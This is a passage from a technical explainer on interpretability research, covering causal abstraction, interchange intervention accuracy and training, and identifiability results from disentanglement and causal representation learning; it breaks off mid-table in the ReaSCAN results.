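# Training neural networks to be interpretable under intervention, and whether the training distorts what is studied

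## Interventions, causal abstraction and the question of distortion

A neural network is a program that turns an input into an output through layers of simple arithmetic. Its weights are the numbers that fix how each layer transforms the one before, and its activations are the numbers it computes along the way for a given input. A training algorithm adjusts the weights step by step until the outputs fit a large set of examples. The resulting network usually works without its makers knowing how. Interpretability research tries to find out, mostly by studying networks after ordinary training. A smaller body of work changes the training itself so that, when a researcher edits the network's activations, its output should change just as the output of a small, readable program would.

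This second approach could give people networks they understand. It could also produce a readable structure in one part of a network while some of the computation that determines the output happens elsewhere. Distinguishing these outcomes requires a precise account of what it means for a program to describe a network, which the theory of causal abstraction provides.

### Networks as causal models

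Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Abstraction*, define a causal model as a set of variables, each with a range of possible values and a mechanism, which is a function that computes the variable's value from the values of other variables. Intervening on a variable means replacing its mechanism with a chosen, fixed value. A neural network already fits this definition, with activations as the variables and the arithmetic of the layers as the mechanisms. Researchers can record every activation exactly, overwrite any of them and run the rest of the computation forward, which no one can do with a brain or an economy. In that sense the causal facts about a network are already known, but people lack a description of them that is short enough to understand.

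Such a description can itself be a causal model with far fewer variables. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Geiger, Lu and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a network that takes three digits, x, y and z, and outputs their sum. A person might first compute S = x + y and then S + z. That two-step program is a high-level causal model, and the hypothesis is that the network works the same way. Correct totals are not enough to confirm this, because a network that added y and z first, or all three digits at once, would give the same totals.

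### Information that is present but unused

Probing is a common way to study what a network represents. The researcher records activations on many inputs and trains a second, usually very simple, model to predict some quantity from them. If this probe can predict x + y from a group of activations, the activations contain that information, but the network may not use it.

Geiger and colleagues prove the point with a small adding network that has three hidden units. The first computes x + y, the second x + y + z, and the third z. The output copies the second unit and gives the other two a weight of zero, so deleting those two would not change any answer. Yet a probe reads x + y from the first unit without error and z from the third, which looks like good evidence that the network follows the two-step program.

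Larger networks show a similar gap. The same paper studies BERT, a language model, after further training to judge whether one sentence follows from another. Probes found the logical relation between the two sentences' object phrases at nearly every location the researchers examined, but interventions found only a few where it affected the answer. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) examined a probe that predicts whether a statement is true from the activations of Gemma-2-9B-Instruct. They broke the activations into features and ranked them by their weight in the probe and, separately, by how sensitive the model's True/False answer was to them. The two top-200 lists had 22 features in common. Removing features that ranked high on both lists flipped up to 27% of answers, compared with 6% for features that ranked high only by probe weight and 1% for random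 features. When the researchers ranked features on one half of the statements and tested on the other, the first two figures were 12% and 8.5%. This suggests that the features ranked high only by probe weight probably do affect the answer, but weakly.

Probes can also miss information that a model uses. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) reports that in the middle layers of image models that count objects, activations at the objects' positions influence the count, but a probe reads the count from them poorly. In the final layers, a probe reads the count well from those positions, but the activations there no longer influence the output.

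### Swapping activations

Testing whether a network uses a representation requires changing that representation and observing the output. The interchange intervention does this with two inputs, for example (1, 2, 3) as the base and (4, 5, 6) as the source.

1. Run the two-step program on the source and note that S = 9.
2. Run the program on the base, but set S to 9 instead of 3. The output is 9 + 3 = 12.
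3. Run the network on the source and record the activations in the part that supposedly holds x + y.
4. Run the network on the base, overwrite that part with the recorded activations, and let the later layers finish.

If the network also outputs 12, the swap supports the hypothesis. In the small network above, overwriting the first unit leaves the output at 6, so the hypothesis fails for that unit even though the probe succeeded there.

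Identifying "the part that supposedly holds x + y" requires choosing an alignment. An alignment assigns each high-level variable its own group of activations, with no overlap between groups, and specifies which activation values count as which value of the variable. It need not cover the whole network. *Causal Abstraction for Mechanistic Interpretability*, the journal version of *Causal Abstraction*, puts the leftover activations in a separate cell and describes them as "forgotten". Much of the dispute over training concerns these unaligned parts of the network.

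Given an alignment, the high-level model is a causal abstraction of the network if matching interventions always have matching effects. For interchange interventions on a variable V, aligned with a network part P, the condition is that for every base b and source s

C(b, V ← s) = N(b, P ← s)

where the left side is the program's output on b with V set to its value on s, and the right side is the network's answer on b with P overwritten by its activations on s. Strictly, swaps test a little less than the full theory asks for. They only ever insert values that some real input produces, and *Causal and Compositional Abstraction* (2026) treats the resulting relation as a weaker one with its own name, interchange abstraction.

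Real networks rarely satisfy the condition for every pair, so researchers report how often it holds. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks*, define interchange intervention accuracy, or IIA, over n possible inputs as

IIA = (1/n²) × Σ match(b, s)

where the sum runs over all pairs of base and source, and match(b, s) is 1 if the equality above holds and 0 if it does not. With many inputs, researchers estimate it from a random sample of pairs.

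Their toy example shows how IIA differs from ordinary accuracy. A network receives two truth values p and q, coded as 1 and 0, and should answer True only if both are true. One hidden unit computes 0.45p + 0.05q, the other computes 0.05p + 0.5q, and the network answers True when their sum exceeds 1. It answers all four inputs correctly, so its ordinary accuracy is 100%. The IIA test aligns the first unit with p and the second with q. In one case, the base input is (False, True), and the first unit's value is replaced with its value on the source input (True, False). After the same swap, the program has two true values and answers True, but the network computes 0.45 + 0.5 = 0.95 and answers False. Six of the 32 such tests over both variables fail, so the IIA is 81.25%.

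That number is less impressive than it sounds, because a swap should change the answer in only a quarter of cases in this task, so a unit with no influence on the output would score 75%. In the adding task, such a unit would score below 7%, since two random pairs of digits seldom have the same sum. An IIA therefore means little without the score that a unit with no influence would get, and in the BERT study Geiger and colleagues calculated success rates only from swaps that should change the label. *Bucketing the Good Apples* (2026) stresses that an average can also hide a pattern, since the description may hold perfectly on one region of inputs and fail on another.

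### Finding an alignment or training one in

There are two ways to get a high IIA. One is analysis, in which the researcher keeps the weights frozen and searches for an alignment under which the swaps produce the expected outputs. This search can be slow because, according to a Stanford AI Lab blog post, the set of possible alignments is astronomically large. For BERT, the search covered 154 combinations of 14 high-level variables and 11 layers, which took more than an hour each on average. Later methods learn the alignment instead of trying candidates one at a time, beginning with *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023), which looks for variables spread across many activations.

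In training, the researcher instead fixes the alignment first, often before the network has learned anything, and then changes the weights until the network fits it. Interchange intervention training (IIT) does this by penalising the network whenever its output after a swap differs from the program's. In the True/False example, a single training step raised IIA to 100% without changing the four ordinary answers. It moved the weight of 0.45 to about 0.50 and the weight of 0.5 to about 0.55, with smaller changes elsewhere.

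The same score is different evidence in the two cases. A frozen network existed before anyone proposed the program, and it could have failed the test. An older type of network, an LSTM, did much worse than BERT under the same search, matching the high-level model on far smaller sets of examples. After training, a high IIA shows that the optimisation reached its target. This is still a fact about the network, and it may be just the fact the researcher wanted. It says much less about what a network would have learned if left alone. (Analysis has its own version of the problem, since a flexible enough search can find alignments that mean very little.)

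### Three things "faithful" can mean

Researchers call an explanation faithful when it matches what the network actually does. For a network trained to be interpretable, "faithful" can refer to three separate claims, and much confusion comes from treating evidence for one as evidence for another.

The weakest claim is that the high-level model is correct, meaning that the aligned parts of the trained network play the roles it gives them. IIA measures this, at least at the output. *Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems* (Méloux, Pimentel and colleagues, 2026) points out that even a perfect IIA does not show that the intermediate variables affect one another as they should. Correctness also depends on the range of inputs. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) argues that people usually want an explanation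 in order to predict behaviour on inputs they have not tried, or after further training. A high-level model that matches the network only on the tested inputs does not help much with either.

Completeness is the further requirement that the high-level model should account for all of the computation that matters to the output. A small extension of the adding example shows how a description of a network can be correct but incomplete. Suppose one unit holds x + y, another holds z, and two added units, c and d, each hold a copy of x. The output is the sum of the first two units, plus c, minus d. Because c and d cancel on every input, swapping values from other inputs into the first two units always gives the total that the two-step program gives, so IIA is 100%. But if the base is (1, 2, 3), overwriting c alone with its value on (4, 5, 6) changes the output from 6 to 9, and nothing in the two-step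 program corresponds to that change.

There is no formal contradiction, because the definition of causal abstraction only covers interventions on aligned parts. There is some case for leaving out c and d in this example, since they never differ in an ordinary run. The case is weaker in a large network, where nobody can be sure that such pairs cancel on every input. Méloux and colleagues think that calling the leftover parts irrelevant is a strong empirical claim that needs its own test. They compared more than thirty measures of explanation quality on ten simulated systems with known correct explanations, and also tested each measure on deliberately broken explanations. Only causal measures reliably separated the valid explanations from the broken ones, and only when they included interventions on the unaligned variables. These systems were idealised and their alignments were built by hand,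 but it is hard to see why the leftover parts of a trained network should be trusted more.

The last claim, transfer, is that what researchers learn from the trained network also holds for a different network, usually a deployed model that nobody trained in this way. Measurements on the trained network alone cannot establish this, and some indirect evidence suggests that transfer is fragile. *The Model Organism Lottery* (2026) studied models deliberately trained to have a known quirk. It found that how easily interpretability tools could detect the quirk depended heavily on the training objective and on how the researchers had generated the data, even when the quirk was equally strong in the models' behaviour. The result does not carry over directly, because those models learned quirks and not readable structure, but it does suggest that two networks that behave alike can look rather different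 inside, depending on how they were trained.

In these terms, the worry about distortion is that training ensures correctness but not completeness or transfer. The IIT penalty applies to outputs after swaps in the aligned parts. It does not reward a network for having no other computation that affects its answers. A network could therefore keep the penalty low by adding the required structure while retaining much of its other computation. A researcher who then measured IIA would be measuring the one property that training had already selected for.

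The opposite hope is that the network really has the structure that training builds in. An intervention gives the same result however the weights were learned. If overwriting an activation changes the answer in the way the program specifies, then the activation plays that role, even if it was trained to. Geiger and colleagues take this position in the paper that introduced IIT, where they call a high-level model that abstracts a network a faithful interpretation of it. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) adds a practical reason: training for performance alone and interpreting afterwards may be a poor way to get a network that is both capable and readable. *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, says built-in structure may also make later analysis more reliable, and suggests using after-the-fact tools to stress-test that structure.

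The hope seems right about correctness. Transfer is not a problem either if people deploy the readable network itself, because the findings then don't have to carry over to a second network. The usual objection has been that such training makes models less efficient, and the journal version of *Causal Abstraction* observed that no state-of-the-art model had an architecture or training loss designed for interpretability. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) weakens that objection. It found that, across three orders of magnitude of computing power, training language models with interpretable structure reduced efficiency by a small, fixed amount, and that larger models did better on every interpretability constraint in the training. But the training targeted these properties directly, and scores on them would probably improve in the same way even if other computation was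 going on beside the readable part. The hope therefore still needs evidence that the readable part is complete.

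## What disentanglement research proved about recovering hidden variables

An alignment connects parts of a network with variables that a person has already named. Disentanglement researchers start without the names and study whether a learning algorithm can find the right variables from data alone. It mostly cannot, and they have proved fairly precisely what must be added to make this possible. Their proofs show what sort of evidence can determine what a coordinate inside a network means, and training for interpretability is one way to supply such evidence.

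### The aim

A simple example is a program that draws pictures of a single shape. For each picture, it randomly picks a size and a brightness, which together determine every pixel. Size and brightness are called the factors of variation. A researcher who sees only the pictures would like a network that converts each one into a short list of numbers, where one number tracks only size and another tracks only brightness. Such a list is called a disentangled representation.

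Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2019), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, note that disentanglement has no single accepted definition, but they describe a shared intuition that a change in one factor should change one coordinate of the representation. Researchers hoped that such representations would be readable, let later systems learn from fewer examples, and support interventions. Many also hoped to learn them unsupervised, from images without labels for the factors.

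### Why the data cannot pick out the true factors

Suppose size z₁ and brightness z₂ are independent, and each follows a standard Gaussian, the bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1. Rotating the pair by 45 degrees gives two new quantities:

w₁ = (z₁ − z₂)/√2 and w₂ = (z₁ + z₂)/√2

w₁ and w₂ each have mean 0 and variance ½ + ½ = 1. Their covariance is (1 − 1)/2 = 0, and for jointly Gaussian quantities zero covariance means independence. So the pair (w₁, w₂) has the same distribution as (z₁, z₂). Plotted as points, both pairs form the same round cloud, which looks the same when rotated.

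A second program draws w₁ and w₂ from bell curves, computes z₁ = (w₁ + w₂)/√2 and z₂ = (w₂ − w₁)/√2, and passes these to the original drawing routine. It produces the same pictures with the same frequencies, so no method that uses only the pictures can determine which program made them. But the programs have different factors. If size goes from 1 to 2 while brightness stays at 1, then (w₁, w₂) goes from (0, 1.41) to (0.71, 2.12), and both numbers change. So a representation that is disentangled for one program is entangled for the other. A person would surely prefer size to "size minus brightness" as a factor, but the pictures do not contain that preference.

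Locatello and colleagues prove that the same thing happens with any two or more independent factors that have a probability density. Rotation alone would not do for most distributions. If both factors were uniform, for instance, the cloud would be a square, and a turned square is visibly different. The proof gets round this by bending the factors into Gaussians first:

1. Replace each factor's value with its percentile, which makes every factor uniform between 0 and 1.
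2. Replace each percentile with the bell-curve value at that percentile, which makes every factor Gaussian.
3. Rotate, using a matrix with no zero entries, so that each new coordinate depends on all the old ones.
4. Undo step 2 and then step 1.

The new factors have the same distribution as the old ones, and almost everywhere each of them depends on every old factor. Infinitely many matrices are suitable, so there are infinitely many alternative sets of factors. *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020), by the same group, points out that the result holds even with unlimited data.

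Locatello and colleagues acknowledge a precursor to their theorem in independent component analysis, the problem of separating mixed signals, such as several voices picked up by several microphones. The sources can be recovered when the mixing is linear and the sources are independent and not Gaussian. Aapo Hyvärinen and Petteri Pajunen showed in 1999 that recovery generally fails once the mixing may be non-linear. As in the rotation example, Gaussian sources are the bad case for linear mixing because a round cloud of points looks the same after it is rotated. Non-linear mixing makes every case as bad because it allows the bending in steps 1 and 2. The 2019 theorem adds an explicit way to construct a rival set of factors that is entangled in every coordinate.

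Unsupervised methods could still work on real pictures, because the theorem covers arbitrary data-generating processes, while real ones may have structure that an algorithm can exploit. An algorithm may have an inductive bias, a built-in tendency to settle on some solutions before others. If that bias suits the structure of the data, the algorithm could find the true factors, but nobody can confirm the match from the data alone.

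The same freedom exists in autoencoders, a common tool for reading networks. An autoencoder has an encoder r that compresses an input x into a code and a decoder q that rebuilds x from the code. Training minimises the reconstruction error ‖x − q(r(x))‖². Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, point out that for any invertible function a,

q(r(x)) = (q ∘ a)(a⁻¹ ∘ r(x))

so an encoder that remixes the code and a decoder that undoes the remixing have exactly the same error. If one solution has a coordinate for speech and another for music, an equally good one blends the two in both coordinates. This is a wider freedom than in the theorem, since nothing here requires the new code to keep the old distribution.

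Researchers train sparse autoencoders on a language model's activations to find readable features. The training penalizes codes with many active coordinates. This partly solves the problem of telling a code apart from its remixings, because most remixings would make a sparse code less sparse. But Joshi and colleagues observe that several different sparse codes can still reach similar values of the full objective, so a low loss does not show that the features are the right ones.

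### Twelve thousand models

To test how much inductive bias helps in practice, Locatello and colleagues ran six popular unsupervised methods on seven sets of images. All six are versions of the variational autoencoder, whose encoder outputs a bell curve for each coordinate instead of a single number, and each encourages disentanglement in its own way. The researchers trained each method on each image set with six strengths of that encouragement and 50 random seeds (the numbers that determine a run's random choices), for a total of more than 12,000 models. The images showed simple things, such as cars or coloured shapes, and the factors behind them were known, so the researchers could score every model against the true factors.

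The choice of method explained only 37% of the variance in the scores. Method and strength together explained 59%, and the random seed accounted for the other 41%. Often a lucky run with a poor setting scored higher than an unlucky run with a good one.

The researchers looked for a way to recognise the lucky runs without labels and did not find one. No method or regularisation strength was best throughout, and quantities available during training, such as the reconstruction error, had no clear relation to the disentanglement scores. They also tried choosing settings on a labelled data set and using them on another. *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) is a longer version of the study, with an eighth data set and more than 14,000 models. In it, borrowed settings did at least as well as a randomly chosen model in 59.6% of trials when the data set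 changed and the score stayed the same. When both changed, the figure was 52.7%, close to chance.

Most disentanglement methods use a penalty to push the coordinates to be uncorrelated, and this worked for codes sampled from the encoder's bell curves. But people normally use the means of those curves as the representation. For several methods, a stronger penalty made the means more correlated.

Different disentanglement scores can also rank the same models in opposite orders. Locatello and colleagues show two models that look about equally disentangled to the eye. The models score 0.66 and 0.33 on one metric, but 0.77 and 0.94 on another.

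The networks and images were small by current standards, and a large modern network may well have more helpful biases. But the theorem applies to networks of any size, and it would still be hard to recognise a good training run without labels.

### Pairs that share some factors

The rotated factors are no longer equivalent to the true ones if the data distinguish the true axes from other directions. Two frames of a video often do, because only a few things change between them. *Weakly-Supervised Disentanglement Without Compromises* (Locatello, Poole and colleagues, 2020) studies pairs of images in which some factors keep their values and the rest take new ones. If only size changes between two images, one number changes in the true code but two change in the rotated code. Requiring every pair to differ in exactly one coordinate therefore rules out the rotated code.

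Their theorem makes these assumptions:

- The factors are independent and continuous, and all have the same distribution.
- The image is a smooth, invertible function of the factors, with a smooth inverse.
- The same number of factors changes in every pair, and the algorithm knows this number but not which factors they are.
- For each factor, two randomly chosen pairs have some chance of sharing that factor as the only one that stayed fixed in both. This excludes factors that always change together.

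Given unlimited data, any model that meets these conditions and reproduces the distribution of pairs recovers the true factors up to order and a separate re-scaling of each. In the notation of *A Dialogue between Causal and Traditional Representation Learning* (2026), the learned coordinate Zⱼ equals ψⱼ(Z*π(j)), where Z* are the true factors, π reorders them and each ψⱼ is an invertible function of one number. So one coordinate tracks size, but it may decrease as size increases or use a stretched scale, and a person still has to find out which coordinate it is. A weaker kind of recovery only matches blocks of coordinates to blocks of factors, with any amount of mixing inside each block.

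In their experiments, Locatello and colleagues did not require knowing how many factors changed. The algorithm estimated the number from how much the two images' coordinates differed. They compared 6,000 models trained on pairs with 9,000 unsupervised ones, and the pair-trained versions that estimated the changes did consistently better. The loss on the pairs also helped identify the good runs, which had failed without supervision. Results were better when fewer factors changed at once. But wrong information did harm. An older method that treats the factor it is given as the only one that changed got worse when others had changed too.

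This is good evidence that a small amount of the right supervision helps a lot, but the researchers made the pairs themselves by resampling known factors. In a real video, some things, such as an object's position and its shadow, may nearly always change together, and then the last assumption fails.

### Consistency and restrictiveness

Telling the algorithm which factor two images share helps more, but it guarantees less than many researchers had believed. Shu, Chen and colleagues (2019) split disentanglement into two properties in *Weakly Supervised Disentanglement with Guarantees*. For example, a generator might draw objects from three coordinates, Z₁, Z₂ and Z₃, where Z₁ is meant to represent size.

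- **Consistency:** while Z₁ stays fixed, size never changes, whatever happens to the other coordinates.
- **Restrictiveness:** when only Z₁ changes, nothing but size changes.

Z₁ disentangles size if it is both consistent with size and restricted to it. Neither property implies the other. If size equals Z₁ and colour equals Z₁ + Z₃, then Z₁ is consistent with size but not restricted to it. If size equals Z₁ + Z₂ and colour equals Z₃, then Z₁ is restricted to size but not consistent with it.

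Shu and colleagues prove what several kinds of supervision guarantee when the trained generator reproduces the supervised data exactly. Labels for a factor, pairs of images that share it, and rankings of images by it guarantee consistency for that factor but not restrictiveness. A model trained with labels for an image's content but not its style may therefore have a content coordinate that also alters the style. Pairs in which only one factor changes guarantee restrictiveness but not consistency.

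The proofs assume that the image determines every factor exactly, but unlike the theorem about pairs with unknown changes, they allow the factors to be correlated. A factor with both guarantees is an invertible function of its own coordinates. The supervision ties each factor to specific coordinates, so the order of the factors is not ambiguous. The remaining factors may be mixed with one another.

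Guarantees can also be combined. Consistency for size and shape together and for shape and colour together implies consistency for shape. Consistency for every individual factor implies full disentanglement, because if each factor responds only to its own coordinate, no coordinate can affect another factor.

Shu and colleagues trained 864 models for one property of one factor and found that the two properties were strongly correlated. No theorem predicts this correlation, so they attribute it to inductive bias. They suspect it had led many researchers to think the supervision guaranteed something it does not. Among the models released with the 2019 study, they found some that were high on one property and low on the other.

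The distinction also applies to networks trained under interventions. The adding network with the cancelling units c and d fails something much like consistency, because the unit aligned with x + y does not have sole control over what x contributes.

### Interventions on the hidden factors

Causal representation learning is the attempt to recover hidden variables that influence one another, and sometimes the graph of those influences. Much of this work uses data from interventions. An intervention here changes the factors in the world that produce the data, as when a biologist alters a gene, rather than a network's activations.

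*Interventional Causal Representation Learning* (Ahuja, Mahajan and colleagues, 2022) uses images of two balls, where the position of one influences the position of the other. Because these factors are dependent, the theorem about pairs with unknown changes does not cover them. The paper's two-step argument holds when the data are a polynomial function of the factors, different factor values always give different data, and the researcher trains an autoencoder whose decoder is a polynomial of the same degree.

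The code must be a linear function of the true factors, plus a constant. With one factor z and degree two, the decoders match only if both the code and its square are at most quadratic in z. If the code itself were quadratic, its square would have degree four, so the code must be linear. With many factors, a code coordinate has the form

ẑₖ = e·zᵢ + (a weighted sum of the other factors) + b

where e and b are constants. Now add data from an intervention that holds zᵢ at some fixed value, and require ẑₖ to be constant on those data. The value need not be known. The other factors still vary in every direction, so any non-zero weight on them would make ẑₖ move. All those weights must be zero, which leaves ẑₖ = e·zᵢ + b. One such intervention per factor therefore recovers every factor up to order, shift and scale, with no assumption about how the factors depend on each other.

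The experiments matched the theory closely where its assumptions held. On simulated polynomial data, using the interventions raised the score for how well single coordinates match single factors from 60–80 to 95–100, where 100 is perfect. The ball images are not a polynomial function of the balls' positions, and for such data the theory guarantees only approximate recovery, given many interventions per factor. On these images, one intervention per factor gave scores of 33 to 43, five gave 77 to 88, and nine did little better than five.

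Later work drops the polynomial assumption but adds other requirements. *Learning Linear Causal Representations from Interventions under General Nonlinear Mixing* (Buchholz, Rajendran and colleagues, 2023) allows almost any mixing but requires simple relations among the factors. *Nonparametric Identifiability of Causal Representations from Unknown Interventions* (2023) drops that requirement too, but needs more interventions. Neither paper requires knowing which factor an intervention hit. In the table below, a perfect intervention cuts a factor off from its causes, while an imperfect one only changes how the factor depends on them.

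| Result | From factors to data | Interventions | What is recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ahuja and colleagues | Invertible polynomial | One per factor, holding it constant | Each factor, up to order, shift and scale |
| Ahuja and colleagues | Invertible polynomial | Imperfect, but the factor's range no longer depends on its causes | Blocks of factors, linearly mixed inside |
| Buchholz and colleagues | Any invertible, differentiable function; factors follow linear equations with Gaussian noise | At least one perfect intervention per factor | Each factor and the causal graph, up to order and scale |
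| Buchholz and colleagues | As above | At least one imperfect intervention per factor, changing more than its noise | Only which factors lie upstream of which |
| *Nonparametric Identifiability of Causal Representations from Unknown Interventions* | Any smooth, invertible function | Two perfect interventions per factor, known to share a target | Each factor, up to order and a smooth re-scaling |

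The two rows for Buchholz and colleagues show that recovery depends on the kind of intervention. When interventions only weaken or alter a factor's dependence on its causes, the factors themselves can no longer be recovered, even if the mixing is linear.

Buchholz and colleagues also show that, under their assumptions, recovering the factors requires at least as many interventions as there are factors. In *Beyond identifiability*, Lee, Jin and Aragam (2026) let each intervention affect several factors at once, so the number they need grows only with the logarithm of the number of factors. Their guarantees also hold for finite samples, whereas most earlier theorems assume unlimited data.

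### What this means for claims about language models

Researchers have no agreed list of the true factors behind a language model's text, so these theorems do not apply directly to language models. Joshi and colleagues argue that a researcher who makes a claim about a model's internals should still follow the same discipline and state the exact quantity in question, the interventions that could reveal it, and which other answers would fit the evidence equally well.

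Their running example is refusal, the behaviour of declining a harmful request. If a probe can predict refusal from a layer's activations, this shows only that the information is present there. If overwriting those activations changes how often the model refuses, a researcher can conclude that the edit affects refusal on the prompts tested. Neither result shows that the edit will work on a new kind of attack, or that the layer holds the model's only refusal mechanism, since other parts might do the same job. Similarly, a vector that makes a model more polite when added to its activations gives some control over politeness, and perhaps over several other things at once, but it need not be a variable that the model itself uses.

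Joshi and colleagues annotated 186 claims from 50 interpretability papers and found that about half could be read as stronger than their evidence allows. The figure is rough because this was a pilot study and depended on judgements about what verbs such as "encodes" imply. They present it as a sign of unsettled terminology rather than unreliable findings.

They also describe sparse shift autoencoders, which apply the idea of pairs to language models. The method learns from pairs of texts that differ in an unknown number of concepts and, under its assumptions, recovers the concepts that vary, up to order and scale. If sentiment and topic always change together in the data, though, it finds some blend of the two. In their view, supervision always has to come from somewhere, either the data or the person who interprets the result. In IIT, it comes from the high-level model, which specifies which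 part of the network should hold each variable but not how that part encodes it.

How precisely the hidden variables must be recovered depends on the use. Joshi and colleagues suggest that a yes-or-no classifier can tolerate any invertible linear mixing of the coordinates, that steering a model may need only the right block of coordinates, and that editing a single fact requires the individual coordinate.

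In a 2025 argument for pragmatic interpretability, Neel Nanda and colleagues propose judging methods by whether they work. They say researchers should pick measurable tasks whose solution would bring them closer to a real goal, and not worry about whether a feature is the uniquely correct one. This view has considerable merit, since steering vectors and probes have been useful without any identifiability theorem to support them. Joshi and colleagues reply that success on a test task supports a broader conclusion only if it rules out other internal explanations that would also pass the test but fail on the real goal. They cite probes built on sparse autoencoder features, which failed when the data changed.

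The reply is convincing for claims about new situations, which matter most for safety. It is a weaker argument for the theorems in particular, because a pragmatist can also test on more varied data, and Joshi and colleagues accept that such testing is a partial solution. Their approach would add advance warning of which changes in the data will break a method, but they leave it to future work to check whether it can provide that warning.

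## Interchange intervention training: three tasks and what the loss guarantees

Interchange intervention training (IIT) avoids the ambiguity that defeats unsupervised methods, because the researcher chooses the variables and their places in the network in advance. *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (Geiger et al., 2022) tests the method on three tasks and proves that a loss of zero makes the program a causal abstraction of the network. The proof is correct, but it covers less than a quick reading suggests.

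### The loss and one training step

For a variable V of the high-level model C, aligned with a part P of a network N with weights θ, the IIT loss is

L(θ) = Σ Loss( C(b, V ← s), N_θ(b, P ← s) )

where the sum runs over pairs of base b and source s. The program's output after the swap serves as the correct label. Loss is an ordinary measure of error, usually cross-entropy, which falls smoothly as the network's score for the correct answer rises. IIA could not do this job, because it only registers whether the final answer is right and gives no direction for a small change in the weights. Researchers usually add the normal task loss, so that the network also learns to answer inputs without any swap.

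A training step on one pair begins with an interchange intervention on both the program and the network. The training algorithm then compares their outputs and works backwards through the network's layers to find how each weight should change.

The gradient passes through the layers after P in the usual way, then splits at P. The activations written into P came from the source run, so their gradient flows back through that run. The gradient for the layer's other activations flows back through the base run. The same early weights produced both runs, so they receive both gradients. The gradient through the source run trains the network to put the right value into P, and the gradient through the base run trains it to keep everything else the answer needs outside P. If the researcher treated the source activations as fixed numbers, the later layers could still learn to use P, but the loss would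 do little to train the early layers to put the right value there.

The small network that computes "p and q", which starts with an IIA of 81.25%, is an example. Its hidden units compute 0.45p + 0.05q and 0.05p + 0.5q, and it outputs True only when their sum exceeds 1. All the failures are swaps that should give True. When the first unit's value comes from a source where p is true, it is 0.5 or 0.45, depending on the source's q. When q is true in the base, the second unit's value is 0.55 or 0.5, depending on the base's p. The four possible sums are 1.05, 1.00, 1.00 and 0.95, and only the first exceeds 1, so three swaps fail. Swapping the second unit instead gives the same four sums and the other three failures.

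The training step that brought this network to an IIA of 100% used the pair with the sum of 0.95, where the base is (False, True) and the source is (True, False). The first unit's value came from the source, where only p is true, so only its weight on p changed, to 0.5012. The second unit's value came from the base, where only q is true, so only its weight on q changed, to 0.5512. The threshold dropped from 1 to 0.9488, and the output weights, which were both 1, became 1.0231 and 1.0256. These figures come from a logistic loss with a learning rate of 0.1. The step raised the sum for this pair to about 1.08, well above the new threshold. No weight in this network gets a double correction, because each hidden unit has its own weights, but nearly all the early weights in a deep network get one.

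Even at an IIA of 100%, the loss here is above zero, because cross-entropy reaches zero only when the network is infinitely confident. The first unit also keeps its weight of 0.05 on q, so a swap that should transfer only p transfers a little of q as well. This does not lower IIA, because the amount is too small to change any answer.

### Pointing at digits

In the first task, MNIST Pointer-Value Retrieval, the network receives an image of four handwritten digits in a two-by-two grid. The top-left digit is a pointer to the correct answer, which is the top-right digit if the pointer is 0 to 3, the bottom-left digit if it is 4 to 6, and the bottom-right digit if it is 7 to 9. In the training images, certain digits never appear in certain positions. For example, 1, 2 and 3 never appear in the top-right corner, although they appear elsewhere. The test images contain the missing combinations.

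The high-level model has one variable for the digit in each corner and a rule that follows the pointer. It takes the digit labels as given, so the network, a ResNet18 image model, still has to learn to recognise handwriting from data. Geiger and colleagues aligned the four variables with the four quadrants of an early layer. They also made the variables typed, so a swap can move activations from one corner to another.

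They compared IIT with two other ways of using the same program. In multi-task training, small classifiers predict each corner's digit from its quadrant, and their errors also adjust the network's weights. In data augmentation, they cut a corner out of one image, paste it into a random corner of another, and use the program to label the result. Networks trained with each method classified more than 99% of the training images correctly.

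| Training | Test accuracy (%) | IIA on training images (%) | IIA on test images (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.00 | 88.80 | 20.60 |
| Multi-task | 0.00 | 89.35 | 20.50 |
| IIT without typed variables | 0.09 | 99.47 | 16.88 |
| Data augmentation | 90.90 | 98.90 | 92.00 |
| IIT | 93.93 | 99.00 | 94.85 |
| IIT and multi-task | 96.01 | 99.10 | 96.64 |

Most of the increase in test accuracy from 0% to 93.93% seems to come from the typed variables. Without them, activations for the top-right corner come only from other top-right corners, so the network is still never trained with a 2 there, and test accuracy stays at 0.09%. Data augmentation also moves digits between corners, and it does nearly as well as IIT even though it involves no internal swaps. Either method can supply the missing information that a digit means the same thing in every corner.

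The location of the swap matters too. The aligned layer in ResNet18 comes after a single convolution, a filter applied to small patches of the image. The network has hardly begun to recognise digits at that depth, so replacing a quadrant of activations is close to replacing a quadrant of the picture. This probably explains why even the standard network has an IIA of 88.80% on its training images. Geiger and colleagues attribute that figure to convolutions, which keep information near its original position, and they report that alignments closer to the output did not work. The label "digit in the top-right corner" is therefore correct in that the quadrant determines which digit the rest of the network will use, but it does not mean that the network has already identified the digit at that layer.

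### Following commands

ReaSCAN, the second task, gives the network a command such as "walk to the small red circle" and a grid of objects, and the network must produce the whole sequence of moves. The high-level model reads size, colour and shape from the command, finds the matching object, computes its distance by row and by column, and writes out the moves. Geiger and colleagues split a 75-number activation vector above the noun into three blocks of 25, one each for size, colour and shape. They split another vector, of 100 numbers, in half for the two distances.

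Each of the four test sets covers a different case withheld from training: a colour and shape combination (yellow squares), a size and shape combination (small cylinders), targets to the south-west, and routes of more than ten moves. In each cell below, the first figure is the percentage of fully correct sequences and the second is IIA by the same standard, averaged over three training runs.

| Training | New colour | New size | New direction | New length |
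|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 56.0 / 44.3 | 41.7 / 35.6 | 0.0 / 0.0 | 5.7 / 0.3 |
| Multi-task | 76.9 / 68.4 | 39.5 / 45.8 | 0.0 / 0.0 | 9.1 / 0.2 |
| IIT | 74.1 / 70.6 | 65.7 / 65.2 | 0.3 / 5.2 | 10.2 / 4.8 |
| IIT and multi-task | 80.4 / 70.7 | 74.8 / 75.3 | 14.7 / 11.8 | 25.8 / 8.5 |

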